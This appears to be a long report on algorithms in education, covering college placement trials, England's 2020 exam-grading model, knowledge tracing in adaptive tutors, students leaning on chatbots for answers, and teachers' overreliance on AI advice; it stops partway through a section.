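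Students in the algorithm group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, down from an average of 3.5, and earned 0.56 more college credits, up from 16.8. The gain in college credits was small and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It was larger and clearer, at 1.3 credits, for students whom the colleges placed in both subjects. Overall pass rates were nearly the same, at 63% of attempted college credits under the algorithm and 64% under the test.

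Most groups of students got more college-level placements, but some gained more than others. In English the increase was 38.5 percentage points for Black students and 29.7 for White students. In maths it was 14 points for women and close to zero for men. Hispanic students gained 3.6 points in maths and White students 10.7, which widened the gap between them. Kopko, Daniels Sarica and Cullinan, in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, followed the students for four and a half years and found little or no effect on gaps in outcomes between groups.

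The algorithm cost the colleges $140 more per student than the test did, mostly for setting it up and typing in high school transcripts by hand. Running it cost only $40 more. Students saved an average of $150 by taking fewer remedial courses, and taxpayers saved as well, which left a total saving of $240 per student.

The trial could not show what happens when a whole college switches to the algorithm. Teachers noticed no change in their classes, but only about half of their students were in the algorithm group. If the algorithm placed everyone, classes would have a different mix of students, particularly in English.

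### Access mattered more than accuracy

By the usual standard, the algorithm predicted better than the test. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in college-level maths passed 50% of the maths credits they attempted, compared with 40% for those whom only the test would have placed there. The figures for English were 53% and 41%.

It would be natural to credit the better predictions for the better results, but the students whom the algorithm moved down are evidence against this. Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, looked only at students on whom the two systems disagreed. Chance had decided which system placed each of these students, and so which course they started in. The table gives the share who completed a college-level course with at least a C within nine terms:

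| | Started in college-level course | Started in remedial course |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, only the algorithm favoured them | 48% | 39% |
| Maths, only the test favoured them | 45% | 40% |
| English, only the algorithm favoured them | 55% | 46% |
| English, only the test favoured them | 45% | 39% |

In every row, students did better if they started in the college-level course, including those the algorithm had recommended for remedial courses. If remedial courses prepared weaker students for the harder course, the second and fourth rows should show the opposite. Those two results are less certain because they cover only 944 and 740 students and the differences are significant only by a lenient standard. Still, they don't support the assumption that a student who is likely to fail is better off in the remedial course.

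Placements are also hard to undo. In maths, 69% of the students whom the algorithm moved up had enrolled in a college-level course by the ninth term, compared with 54% of similar students whom the test had sent to remedial courses. The gap had shrunk from 40 points in the first term as students finished their remedial courses. But 46% of the students sent to remedial courses had still not reached the course that the algorithm would have let them take on arrival, even though they formally only had to pass the remedial course first.

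A college could instead place students by how much they would gain from each course. Bergman and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate this, and found that remedial courses would benefit only about 10% of students in maths and 6% in English. The 10% in maths had *higher* high school grades, on average, than everyone else. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a low chance of passing doesn't prove a student needs remedial teaching.

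If access to college-level courses is what helps students, a college may not need a model to place them. Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024), in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, combined the New York trial with another at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students in all. The five colleges used a simple rule that placed students directly into the college-level course if they met any one of several thresholds, such as a minimum high school grade average set between 2.3 and 3.0. The rule could not move anyone down. After three terms, students it moved up were 11 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level maths than similar students placed by test, and 16 points more likely to have completed college-level English. The New York algorithm's effects after three terms were 10 points in maths and 9 in English.

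The two approaches were never compared at the same college, so this evidence doesn't prove the rule is better. But it does make the weighted algorithm hard to defend under the necessity test. The simple rule seems to help at least as much, students can check it, and it doesn't hold back anyone the old test would have let in.

This evidence does not show that colleges should abolish remedial courses. In the combined data, 62% of the students who took a maths placement test would have gone into a remedial course under either system, so the trials cannot show how those students would have done in the college-level course. Kopko and Daniels recommend letting more students take the college-level course with a support class alongside it, which might reduce the number who fail. Bergman and colleagues are less keen on this, since their estimates suggest that few students gain from the remedial material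 in any form.

### The students who were never let in

The other assumption was that the estimate of p is right. A college knows whether a student passed the higher course only if she took it. If the college has always kept out students with low test scores, it has no record of how such students do in the course, yet a new model has to predict this. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. It affects any model trained on the results of earlier selection, including one for university admissions.

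Suppose a college has admitted only students who scored at least 60 on its English test, and that among them the score did not affect who went on to pass. A model trained on these students' records will learn to ignore the score. That may be a serious mistake for an applicant who scored 20, but the college has no records of such students with which to correct the model.

Normally nobody can measure this error. At one of the seven colleges, though, 99% of students in English and 93% in maths would have got into the higher course under at least one of the two systems. Because students were assigned to a system at random, Bergman and colleagues could see how nearly every kind of student did in the higher course. They trained one model only on students the test would have let in, as a college normally has to, and another without that restriction, then compared the predictions.

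In maths the restriction hardly mattered. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement, and their average squared errors were 0.23 and 0.22. In English the correlation was only 0.22, and the restricted model's error was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the other model. The restricted English model was therefore less accurate than giving every student a 50% chance, which would produce an error of 0.25. School grades and test scores were less closely related to success among students the test would have let in than among the rest, so a model trained only on the first group predicted poorly for the second.

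These results come from a single college, with about 900 students in English, and the size of the error will differ elsewhere. But a supplier that tests its model only on students who were let in would have missed the problem. A college can check for it by admitting a few randomly chosen students from below the cut-off and seeing how they do. Given how the New York students fared when they moved up, this is unlikely to harm them much.

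At the same college, the researchers could test for bias more strictly by comparing students who were equally likely to pass. Under ACCUPLACER, a Black student was about 15 percentage points less likely to get into college-level maths than an equally capable White student, and a woman about 13 points less likely than an equally capable man. The algorithm cut these gaps to about 6 and 2 points. In English, the gap between Black and White students was 21 points under ACCUPLACER and practically zero under the algorithm. The English result is less impressive because the algorithm seems to have let almost everyone at this college into college-level English.

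### England's exam grades in 2020

The New York algorithm mostly gave students more opportunities, but a model that England used in August 2020 mostly lowered the grades teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model within days.

#### How the model worked

When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which decide most English students' university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers in each subject for the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

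The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that these grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted what students would achieve on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones.

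Ofqual predicted the spread of grades at each school, then gave out the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. For A levels, it based this prediction on the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted the prediction up or down if that year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams English students take at 16.

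Ofqual's own worked example has a school where 89 students took a subject in three years, of whom 6 got an A* and 4 failed. If 30 students of similar ability take it this year, the school gets roughly this:

| A* | A | B | C | D | E | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The student the teacher ranked third gets an A, however brilliant she is, because the school has only two A* grades to give. The student ranked thirtieth fails, even if the teacher was sure everyone would pass. In a class this size, the grades teachers had proposed did not affect the result.

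#### Who lost and who gained

The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed in England (some 280,000 grades). Most of these fell by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. This is true, but a one-grade difference can determine whether a student gets into their chosen university.

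Ofqual's method gave students in small classes a large advantage. Past results are a poor guide when only three students a year take a subject, so Ofqual left teachers' grades unchanged for groups of about five or fewer and gave them some weight for groups of up to about 15. Those grades were generous, and students in large classes lost the benefit of them. In Latin, where 72% of schools had very small groups, the share of A* grades was 19 percentage points higher than Ofqual's national model predicted. In maths, where 9% of schools did, it was 0.2 points higher.

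Private schools have more small classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools. Ofqual had not set out to favour private schools, but its own simulations had predicted noticeably inflated results in 14 A-level subjects. The effect on poorer students is less clear. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and final ones was larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at lower grades.

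#### Why it was withdrawn, and which test it failed

Students got their results on 13 August. Many lost university places and protested in the streets. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams but suspended them hours later. The government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August, when some university courses were already full. Every student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

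No court ruled on whether the model was proportionate. Its aim was legitimate, since universities and employers need grades that mean the same at every school and in every year. It was suitable for keeping national results steady, as the share of grades at A or above rose by only 2.4 points. It was less suitable for Ofqual's other aim of giving each student the grade she would have got. In tests on 2019 data, the model came within one grade for over 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but those tests left out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject and assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly. Ofqual points out that ordinary exam marking is about as inconsistent, which is a fair comparison of error rates, but a student who sits an exam can affect the result.

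The model arguably passed the necessity test too. Ofqual tried several alternatives and picked the most accurate, and simply accepting the teachers' grades would not have kept results steady.

It failed most clearly on the balance of benefit and harm. Stable national grades gave a real but small benefit to each person who uses them, while individual students could lose a university place because of what others at their school had scored in earlier years. A very able student at a school with weak results had the most to lose, and no workable way to show that she was an exception.

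The placement formula helps to explain what changed on 17 August. Ofqual had compared models mainly by how often they gave exactly the right grade, which treats a grade that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad. The government then gave everyone the higher of two grades. The predictions were the same as before, but the government now treated a grade that was too low as much worse than one that was too high. As a result, an A from 2020 meant less than an A from 2019, and some popular courses had more qualified applicants than places.

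### Would people place students more fairly?

One response to cases like Ofqual's is to leave such decisions to teachers and counsellors. The most serious objection is that people are biased too, and less automation can mean more bias. A counsellor may steer a poor child away from advanced maths without noticing, and a school can't check for this by testing the counsellor on 10,000 cases, as it could with an algorithm.

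Broward County in Florida used to rely on teachers and parents to suggest which children to test for gifted programmes. When it began screening every child instead, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified under the same standards. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied the change and concluded that the old process had systematically overlooked these children.

Some American states now take some placement decisions away from school staff. In 2017 two North Carolina newspapers reported that schools were leaving thousands of low-income children with top maths scores out of advanced classes. The next year the state passed a law that guarantees a place in advanced maths to students who reach the highest level on the state maths test and stops schools from removing them without a parent's written consent. A 2023 Texas law requires districts to enrol the top 40% of fifth-graders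 in advanced maths for sixth grade unless their parents opt out.

The best-measured effects come from an earlier local policy in Wake County, North Carolina. From 2010 the district assigned middle-school students to accelerated maths if a statistical model predicted at least a 70% chance that they would pass algebra. Shaun Dougherty, Joshua Goodman and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap in placement between richer and poorer students with the same skills and, to a lesser extent, the gap between races. By comparing students just above and just below the cut-off, they also found that acceleration had no clear effect on test scores and lowered maths grades, but raised the chance of taking and passing geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points. Most accelerated students had nevertheless left the fast track by high school.

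Dallas introduced automatic enrolment several years before the Texas law. The share of its Black sixth-graders in honours maths rose from about 17% in 2018 to 43% a few years later, and the share of Hispanic sixth-graders rose from about a third to nearly 60%. There was no comparison group, but a change that large is hard to explain without the policy. Higher enrolment doesn't show that students learned more, however.

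More automation is not necessarily fairer, though the objection is right that unaided human judgement is a poor default. ACCUPLACER was fully automatic and treated equally capable students less equally than the algorithm that replaced it. Automation can also preserve human bias. Ofqual's model never changed a teacher's ranking, so if prejudice had led a teacher to rank a student too low, the model turned that ranking into a lower grade.

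The state laws and the Minnesota and Wisconsin rule are both simple, and both work in only one direction. A student who qualifies moves up automatically, and only a parent, if anyone, can hold that student back. This suits the evidence from New York, where holding students back did more harm than faculty had feared letting them in would do. It also fits UNESCO's view that a person should make decisions that are hard to reverse.

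One-way rules still give no guarantee to a student just below the threshold, so a teacher's opinion decides her case as before. Schools therefore need a second way in for these students, such as good course grades, and a record of whom staff let in that way. Without that record, the old bias could continue unnoticed below the threshold.

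## Adaptive tutoring: small decisions that add up

A placement decision lasts a term or a year, but a teacher can almost instantly undo any single choice that an adaptive tutoring program makes. It would be absurd to give each of these choices the scrutiny that a remedial placement deserves. But the program makes hundreds of them in a term, and together they affect how much maths a student has learned by June.

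### How the software estimates what a student knows

Many programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It treats each skill, such as adding fractions, as something a student either knows or doesn't, and estimates the probability P that she knows it. The calculation needs four numbers:

- the prior, which is the value of P before the first question
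- the guess rate g, the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly anyway
- the slip rate s, the chance that a student with the skill answers wrongly
- the learning rate t, the chance that a student without the skill picks it up while working on a question

After each answer, the program revises P:

correct answer: P′ = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

wrong answer: P′ = P × s / [P × s + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

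A correct answer comes either from a student who has the skill and doesn't slip or from one who lacks it and guesses well. The top line gives the probability that she has the skill, given that she answered correctly. The program then allows for the chance that she has just learned it:

new P = P′ + (1 − P′) × t

Suppose the prior is 0.3, the guess rate 0.2, the slip rate 0.1 and the learning rate 0.1. A correct first answer gives P′ = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises this to 0.69. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for questions that are easier to guess:

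| Correct answers in a row | P if the guess rate is 0.2 | P if the guess rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 4 | – | 0.951 |

The usual threshold for mastery is 0.95, so the student moves on after three correct answers at the lower guess rate and after four at the higher one. A careless mistake on the third question would lower P from 0.92 to 0.63, and she would need two more correct answers to pass.

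The result depends on numbers someone has to supply. If students can really guess 40% of the answers but the program assumes 20%, it shows 0.98 after three correct answers when it should show 0.89. A student who knows nothing and learns nothing will get three right in a row about 6% of the time, instead of the 1% or so expected at a 20% guess rate. Programs don't always estimate these numbers separately for each skill. Lynnette, an equation-solving tutor for middle schools, used the same four values for every skill (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*).

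### How small errors accumulate

#### Moving on too early

At a threshold of 0.95, about one student in 20 will move on without the skill. Over a course of 100 skills, the average student will miss about five, and later skills may depend on them.

The gaps affect some students more than others. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of picking up a skill at each question, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted one knowledge-tracing model to a mix of both groups and compared it with the simpler rule of moving students on after several correct answers in a row.

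| Rule | Slow learners who moved on without the skill | Fast learners who did | Needless questions per skill (slow / fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing, one model for all | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

At the rates in the top row, a slow learner would finish 100 skills with five or six gaps and a fast learner would probably have none. Requiring five correct answers nearly closes the gaps but doubles the needless practice. As with a placement cut-off, someone has to decide which error is worse. In the simulation, a non-adaptive program that gave everyone the same amount of practice would have to set about 46 needless questions per skill to get the difference between slow and fast learners as low as knowledge tracing did.

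Corbett and Anderson had seen the same pattern in real students when they introduced the method. They adjusted the model to each student, but in later experiments weaker students still did worse on tests, even though the model predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material. One possible reason is that people often learn gradually, while the model treats each skill as learned all at once. When Doroudi and Brunskill simulated gradual learners, the program classified slow learners as having mastered a skill while they were still getting only about half the questions right. Fitting a separate model to slow learners didn't help.

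The mistake is larger when the model is based on the wrong group of students. In simulations in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022), slow learners taught with a model suited to fast learners learned only 61% to 64% of the skills. Fast learners taught with a model suited to slow learners did 184 exercises to learn 20 skills, when 121 would have been enough. A version that estimated each student's speed from her answers taught both groups about 97% of the skills, with almost no unnecessary exercises.

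They also found that a common fairness check can miss unequal learning. One model predicted students' next answers about equally well for two groups, yet one group learned 29% of the skills and the other 75%. A supplier that compared only prediction accuracy would have judged the model fair. These results all come from simulations, so they show how a program can fail particular students, but not how often this happens in schools.

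#### Practising too long

There is better evidence from classrooms on needless practice. Xia and colleagues analysed the work of 164 middle-school students who were solving equations with a tutoring program. On average, students did 18.3 steps that involved simplifying a division, 9.8 of them after they had mastered the skill by the program's standard. But they averaged only about one step on adding or subtracting variables, and 6.7% of them mastered that skill.

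Students get needless practice partly because a long equation usually ends with the same easy steps as a short one, so a student who needs practice on the early steps has to repeat the final ones too. In a simulation, letting students skip the rest of a problem once they had mastered all the remaining steps cut needless practice by about a third. An earlier project cut needless practice in a geometry tutor, which saved time without reducing what students learned.

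Some apparently needless practice may be useful, though. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, studied 543 users of Rori, a maths tutor that African students reach through WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 83% for those who finished above 0.98. Allowing for other differences between students and questions reduced this gap to about 4 percentage points. This gives some support for a higher threshold, but the students weren't randomly assigned to more practice.

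#### Getting stuck

Some students answer question after question on a skill without mastering it. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong called this "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in snow. They defined it as failing to get three correct answers in a row within the first ten tries. Counting each pairing of a student with a skill as one case, they found it in 31% of the cases they studied in one program and 38% in another.

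How often students get stuck depends heavily on the program and the definition. In *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied two definitions to three data sets and got rates from 0.6% to 24%. In each data set, fewer than half of the cases that met either definition met both. But after only four steps, a model that used only the student's percentage of correct answers found 77% of the students who would get stuck under one of the definitions, and about 94% of its warnings were right. A program that gives such a student a fifteenth similar problem is therefore not using information it already has.

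### Can a path be undone if every step can?

The case for light oversight is that an unnecessary fractions problem wastes a minute and does no lasting harm. The program also gets new evidence with every answer, far more often than a registrar reconsiders a placement. If a teacher had to approve each choice, the program could no longer adapt, and every student would be back to the same worksheet. On this view, a school should check that the program works in general and then leave it alone.

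This reasoning applies to each step separately. Over many steps, random errors largely cancel out, but errors with a common cause do not. Suppose 900 decisions each put a student one minute ahead of or behind where she should be. If the direction is random, she will typically end up about 30 minutes off, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number. If every error goes the same way, she will end up 15 hours off. A badly fitting model or an inaccurate estimate of how often students guess correctly produces errors in the same direction, because the program uses the same numbers every time.

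Take Nadia, an invented fifth-grader who is good at maths but still learning English. Her school's program moves students on after three correct answers in a row. If a student answers correctly with probability q, the number of questions she needs on average is:

questions per skill = (1 − q³) / [q³ × (1 − q)]

A student who knows a skill but slips on 10% of questions needs an average of 3.7 questions to get three right in a row. Nadia, a student who misreads half of the word problems, needs an average of 14.

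In September the program's diagnostic test, which also consists of word problems, starts Nadia at the beginning of the fourth-grade material. The material covers 50 skills, all of which she already has. At 20 questions a week, a fluent reader would finish them in about nine weeks. Nadia takes 35, nearly the whole school year.

The case for light oversight is right about each step. None of the 700 questions did Nadia any noticeable harm, and a teacher who checked one would have seen a student making repeated mistakes and getting more practice. In June the teacher can move her up to sixth-grade work with a click, but she has still missed the fifth-grade maths that it builds on. The effect is much like that of a year in a remedial class, except that nobody decided to put her in one. By UNESCO's standard, a person should have made that decision, because the year as a whole is hard to reverse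 even though no single question is.

A teacher could have prevented this without reviewing all 700 choices. After five weeks Nadia had finished about seven skills, when a student who knew the material would have finished 27. By Beck and Gong's definition, she would also have been wheel-spinning on about half of her skills. The program could have flagged both signs, but it couldn't tell a reading problem from a maths problem. A teacher could have done so by reading a few questions aloud. Spending five minutes with each of 25 students would take about two hours every six weeks.

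A single tutoring choice needs much less scrutiny than a placement decision, but a year of tutoring choices, taken together, needs about as much. The school should also examine the settings that affect every choice, such as the starting level and the mastery threshold. Whether the EU AI Act counts adaptive tutoring programs as high-risk is a separate, legal question.

### What teachers do with the recommendations

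Checking a student's path works only if teachers look at it and are willing to change it. In *The role of teacher-AI collaboration in curriculum adaptivity*, De Mooij, Vermeire and colleagues followed four expert primary teachers in the Netherlands as they began using a tool that suggested how many lessons a topic needed and which students should repeat some of those lessons. The teachers kept weekly diaries and talked through their thinking as they planned.

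Two of the four teachers let the tool pick the students who should repeat lessons but kept comparing its choices with their own. Some teachers expected to check less as they came to trust it. When its suggestions didn't match what they had seen in class, some sensibly began watching it more closely. Trust rose overall, especially among those who had started with little, and most of the four reported slightly less work preparing lessons. The study can't show whether the teachers who kept checking did better, because it included only four teachers and has no results yet on which suggestions they accepted or how much their students learned.

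Teachers can also ignore the software's information, as many Wisconsin districts did with their dropout predictions. An experiment on the maths platform ASSISTments tested whether students benefit when teachers do look at it. Researchers randomly chose which of 330 teachers new to the platform would see a message encouraging them to open the report on their students' work. Among teachers who opened the report because of the message, more students completed the next assignment. The experiment found no significant effect on how many students started it or how well they did. Looking at one report may therefore lead more students to finish their work, but it isn't clear that it helps them learn more. Using the reports all year to change what students work on might achieve more, but the experiment didn't test that.

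### Do students learn more?

Conventional adaptive tutoring can raise test scores, although the benefit may not appear in the first year. RAND ran a large randomised trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines tutoring software with a textbook, in 147 American schools. Its 2014 report found no effect in the first year. In the second year, high-school students gained enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The trial tested the whole course, so the software's choice of problems may account for only part of the gain.

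A more recent experiment tested the choice of problems directly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutors built on language models, describes a five-month high-school project in which Chung and colleagues paired such a tutor with software that adjusted the difficulty of practice to each student. On a final exam without any help, students who had practised this way did better than those who had worked through a fixed sequence.

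Language-model tutors can now match human tutors in at least some settings. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 participants improved on questions from the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school. The average gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor matched an expert human tutor at about 1/918 of the cost per percentage point gained. In a 2025 trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor at home than from an active-learning class on the same material. But university students and GRE candidates have chosen to study, so these results may not carry over to a ten-year-old who doesn't want to.

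A tutor can also teach well without adapting to the student. A language model, for example, can explain fractions very well without keeping any estimate of what the student knows. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of language-model tutors. Seventy-seven assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any result for the learner or the task. Only nine combined an estimate of what the student knew, a choice based on that estimate, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured result. Adak and colleagues also cite a test by Borchers and Shou in which information about a student's errors had only a limited effect on how language models taught. A school paying for personalisation should therefore ask for evidence that the tutor treats different students differently and that they learn.

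### When students rely on the tutor for answers

Nadia's problem was that the program misjudged her. A student can also learn less by letting a tutor do her work, even if everything it tells her is correct. Overreliance usually means following algorithmic advice when it is wrong, but a student who copies a correct solution misses the practice that would have taught her the method.

The best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, report. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session they practised with one of three kinds of help and then took an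 exam without any:

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes only | Exam score, compared with books and notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, the same model with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The safeguards were fairly simple. GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, later told FutureEd that students use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning".

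The hints prevented most of the harm, but students with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than those who had only books, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. A school that judged either version by practice scores would have considered it a great success. The trial was short and used a 2023 model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers and might be more tempted to.

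Later research mostly supports the view that the design of the help matters. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews randomised trials of AI feedback, including one in which almost all of the benefits disappeared once students no longer had the feedback. Unlike the Turkish students with GPT Base, they ended up no worse than the other students. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers and made it focus on strategy and reflection. The gains at Harvard also came from a tutor designed to make students do the work.

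Outside experiments, students can open a chatbot in another window, whatever safeguards the school's own tutor has. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. In a related placement test, time spent on word problems also fell among unsupervised students, but not among supervised ones.

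Students also seem to have remembered less. On randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of answering such a question correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and most of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to explain without AI use why results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

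Students' own opinions are unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with advice from a chatbot, which was deliberately wrong on six of the problems. Students who followed more of the wrong advice tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards and to be more satisfied with it. This was a small pilot study and can't show cause and effect, but it is a reason not to judge a tutor by a satisfaction survey.

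Copied answers also corrupt the program's estimates. Knowledge tracing is based on the assumption that a student without the skill will usually get the question wrong. If she pastes each question into a chatbot, she will get nearly all of them right whether she has the skill or not, so her answers are almost no evidence of what she knows. In the earlier example, three copied answers would still raise P from 0.3 to 0.98, and the program would move her on to harder work that she is even less able to do alone. Her teacher would see excellent progress, and a short supervised quiz without AI would show whether it was real.

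## Overreliance: what it is and what experiments with educators found

Many safeguards for students depend on an adult noticing that software is wrong. A counsellor has until Friday to cancel Joel's support class, and a teacher can read a few word problems aloud with Nadia and discover that she knows the maths. Neither safeguard helps if the adult accepts the software's mistake. Researchers have recently measured how often teachers, tutors and trainee teachers do this, and how often they reject correct advice.

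### How to measure it

Experiments usually express overreliance and its opposite, under-reliance (rejecting advice that is right), as error rates:

overreliance rate = wrong decisions where the advice was wrong / all cases where the advice was wrong

under-reliance rate = wrong decisions where the advice was right / all cases where the advice was right

Suppose a teacher checks 100 marks that software has proposed, 20 of which are wrong. She corrects 8 of the wrong marks and lets 12 stand, so her overreliance rate is 60%. She also changes 8 of the 80 right marks for the worse, which is an under-reliance rate of 10%. At the end, 80 marks are right, exactly as many as before she started. In general, if a is the share of cases in which the advice is right:

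share of right decisions = a × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance rate)

When the software is right 80% of the time, a one-percentage-point rise in under-reliance causes as many wrong decisions as a four-point rise in overreliance. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a school shouldn't do if some of them deny a student a place on a course.

How often people agree with the software is a poor substitute for these rates. The teacher agreed with 84 of the 100 marks. A colleague who kept 84 marks at random, without reading any of the work, would have the same agreement rate but would let about 17 of the 20 wrong marks stand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Someone who rejects everything the software proposes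 can look excellent if only overreliance is measured.

A high overreliance rate doesn't prove that the advice caused the errors, because the cases that software gets wrong may also be hard for people. Researchers can check by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. They can also ask each person for a decision before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. They can then count how often people who were wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice. But answering first may make people more critical, and most school software shows its advice straight away.

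For marks and other numbers, researchers also use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a teacher would have given an essay an 8 but settles on a 7 after seeing that the software gave it a 5, the weight of advice is one third, because the teacher moved one third of the way towards the software's grade. That change is good if the essay deserved a 7 and bad if it deserved an 8, so interpreting this measure also requires knowing the correct grade.

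### Acting on a wrong alert, or missing a silent one

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't point it out.

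An instructor who sees "AI content: 87%" above an innocent student's essay and then reads it looking for signs of guilt risks an error of commission. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* explains that such a number is influential because teachers usually can't observe how a student wrote something, and because a precise percentage seems authoritative even to people who know that detectors make mistakes.

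An error of omission is harder to notice. If Joel's "on track" classmate stops handing in homework in November, a counsellor who works from the dashboard may not ask why. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on medical software, argues that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and that the more they trust the system, the more readily they do this. The theory is about hospitals, but an early-warning dashboard works in much the same way. If the theory is right, a dashboard can harm students it never flags, because staff who would once have noticed their problems stop looking for them.

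The main experiments with educators all tested explicit advice, so they provide evidence only about errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. To study errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, researchers would have to give counsellors an ordinary caseload that includes some unflagged students in trouble, and record which counsellors find them.

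### The Greek marking experiment

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while the others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

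The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct answers and doubled them had a gap of 0.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
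| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

#### Is it 22% or 14%?

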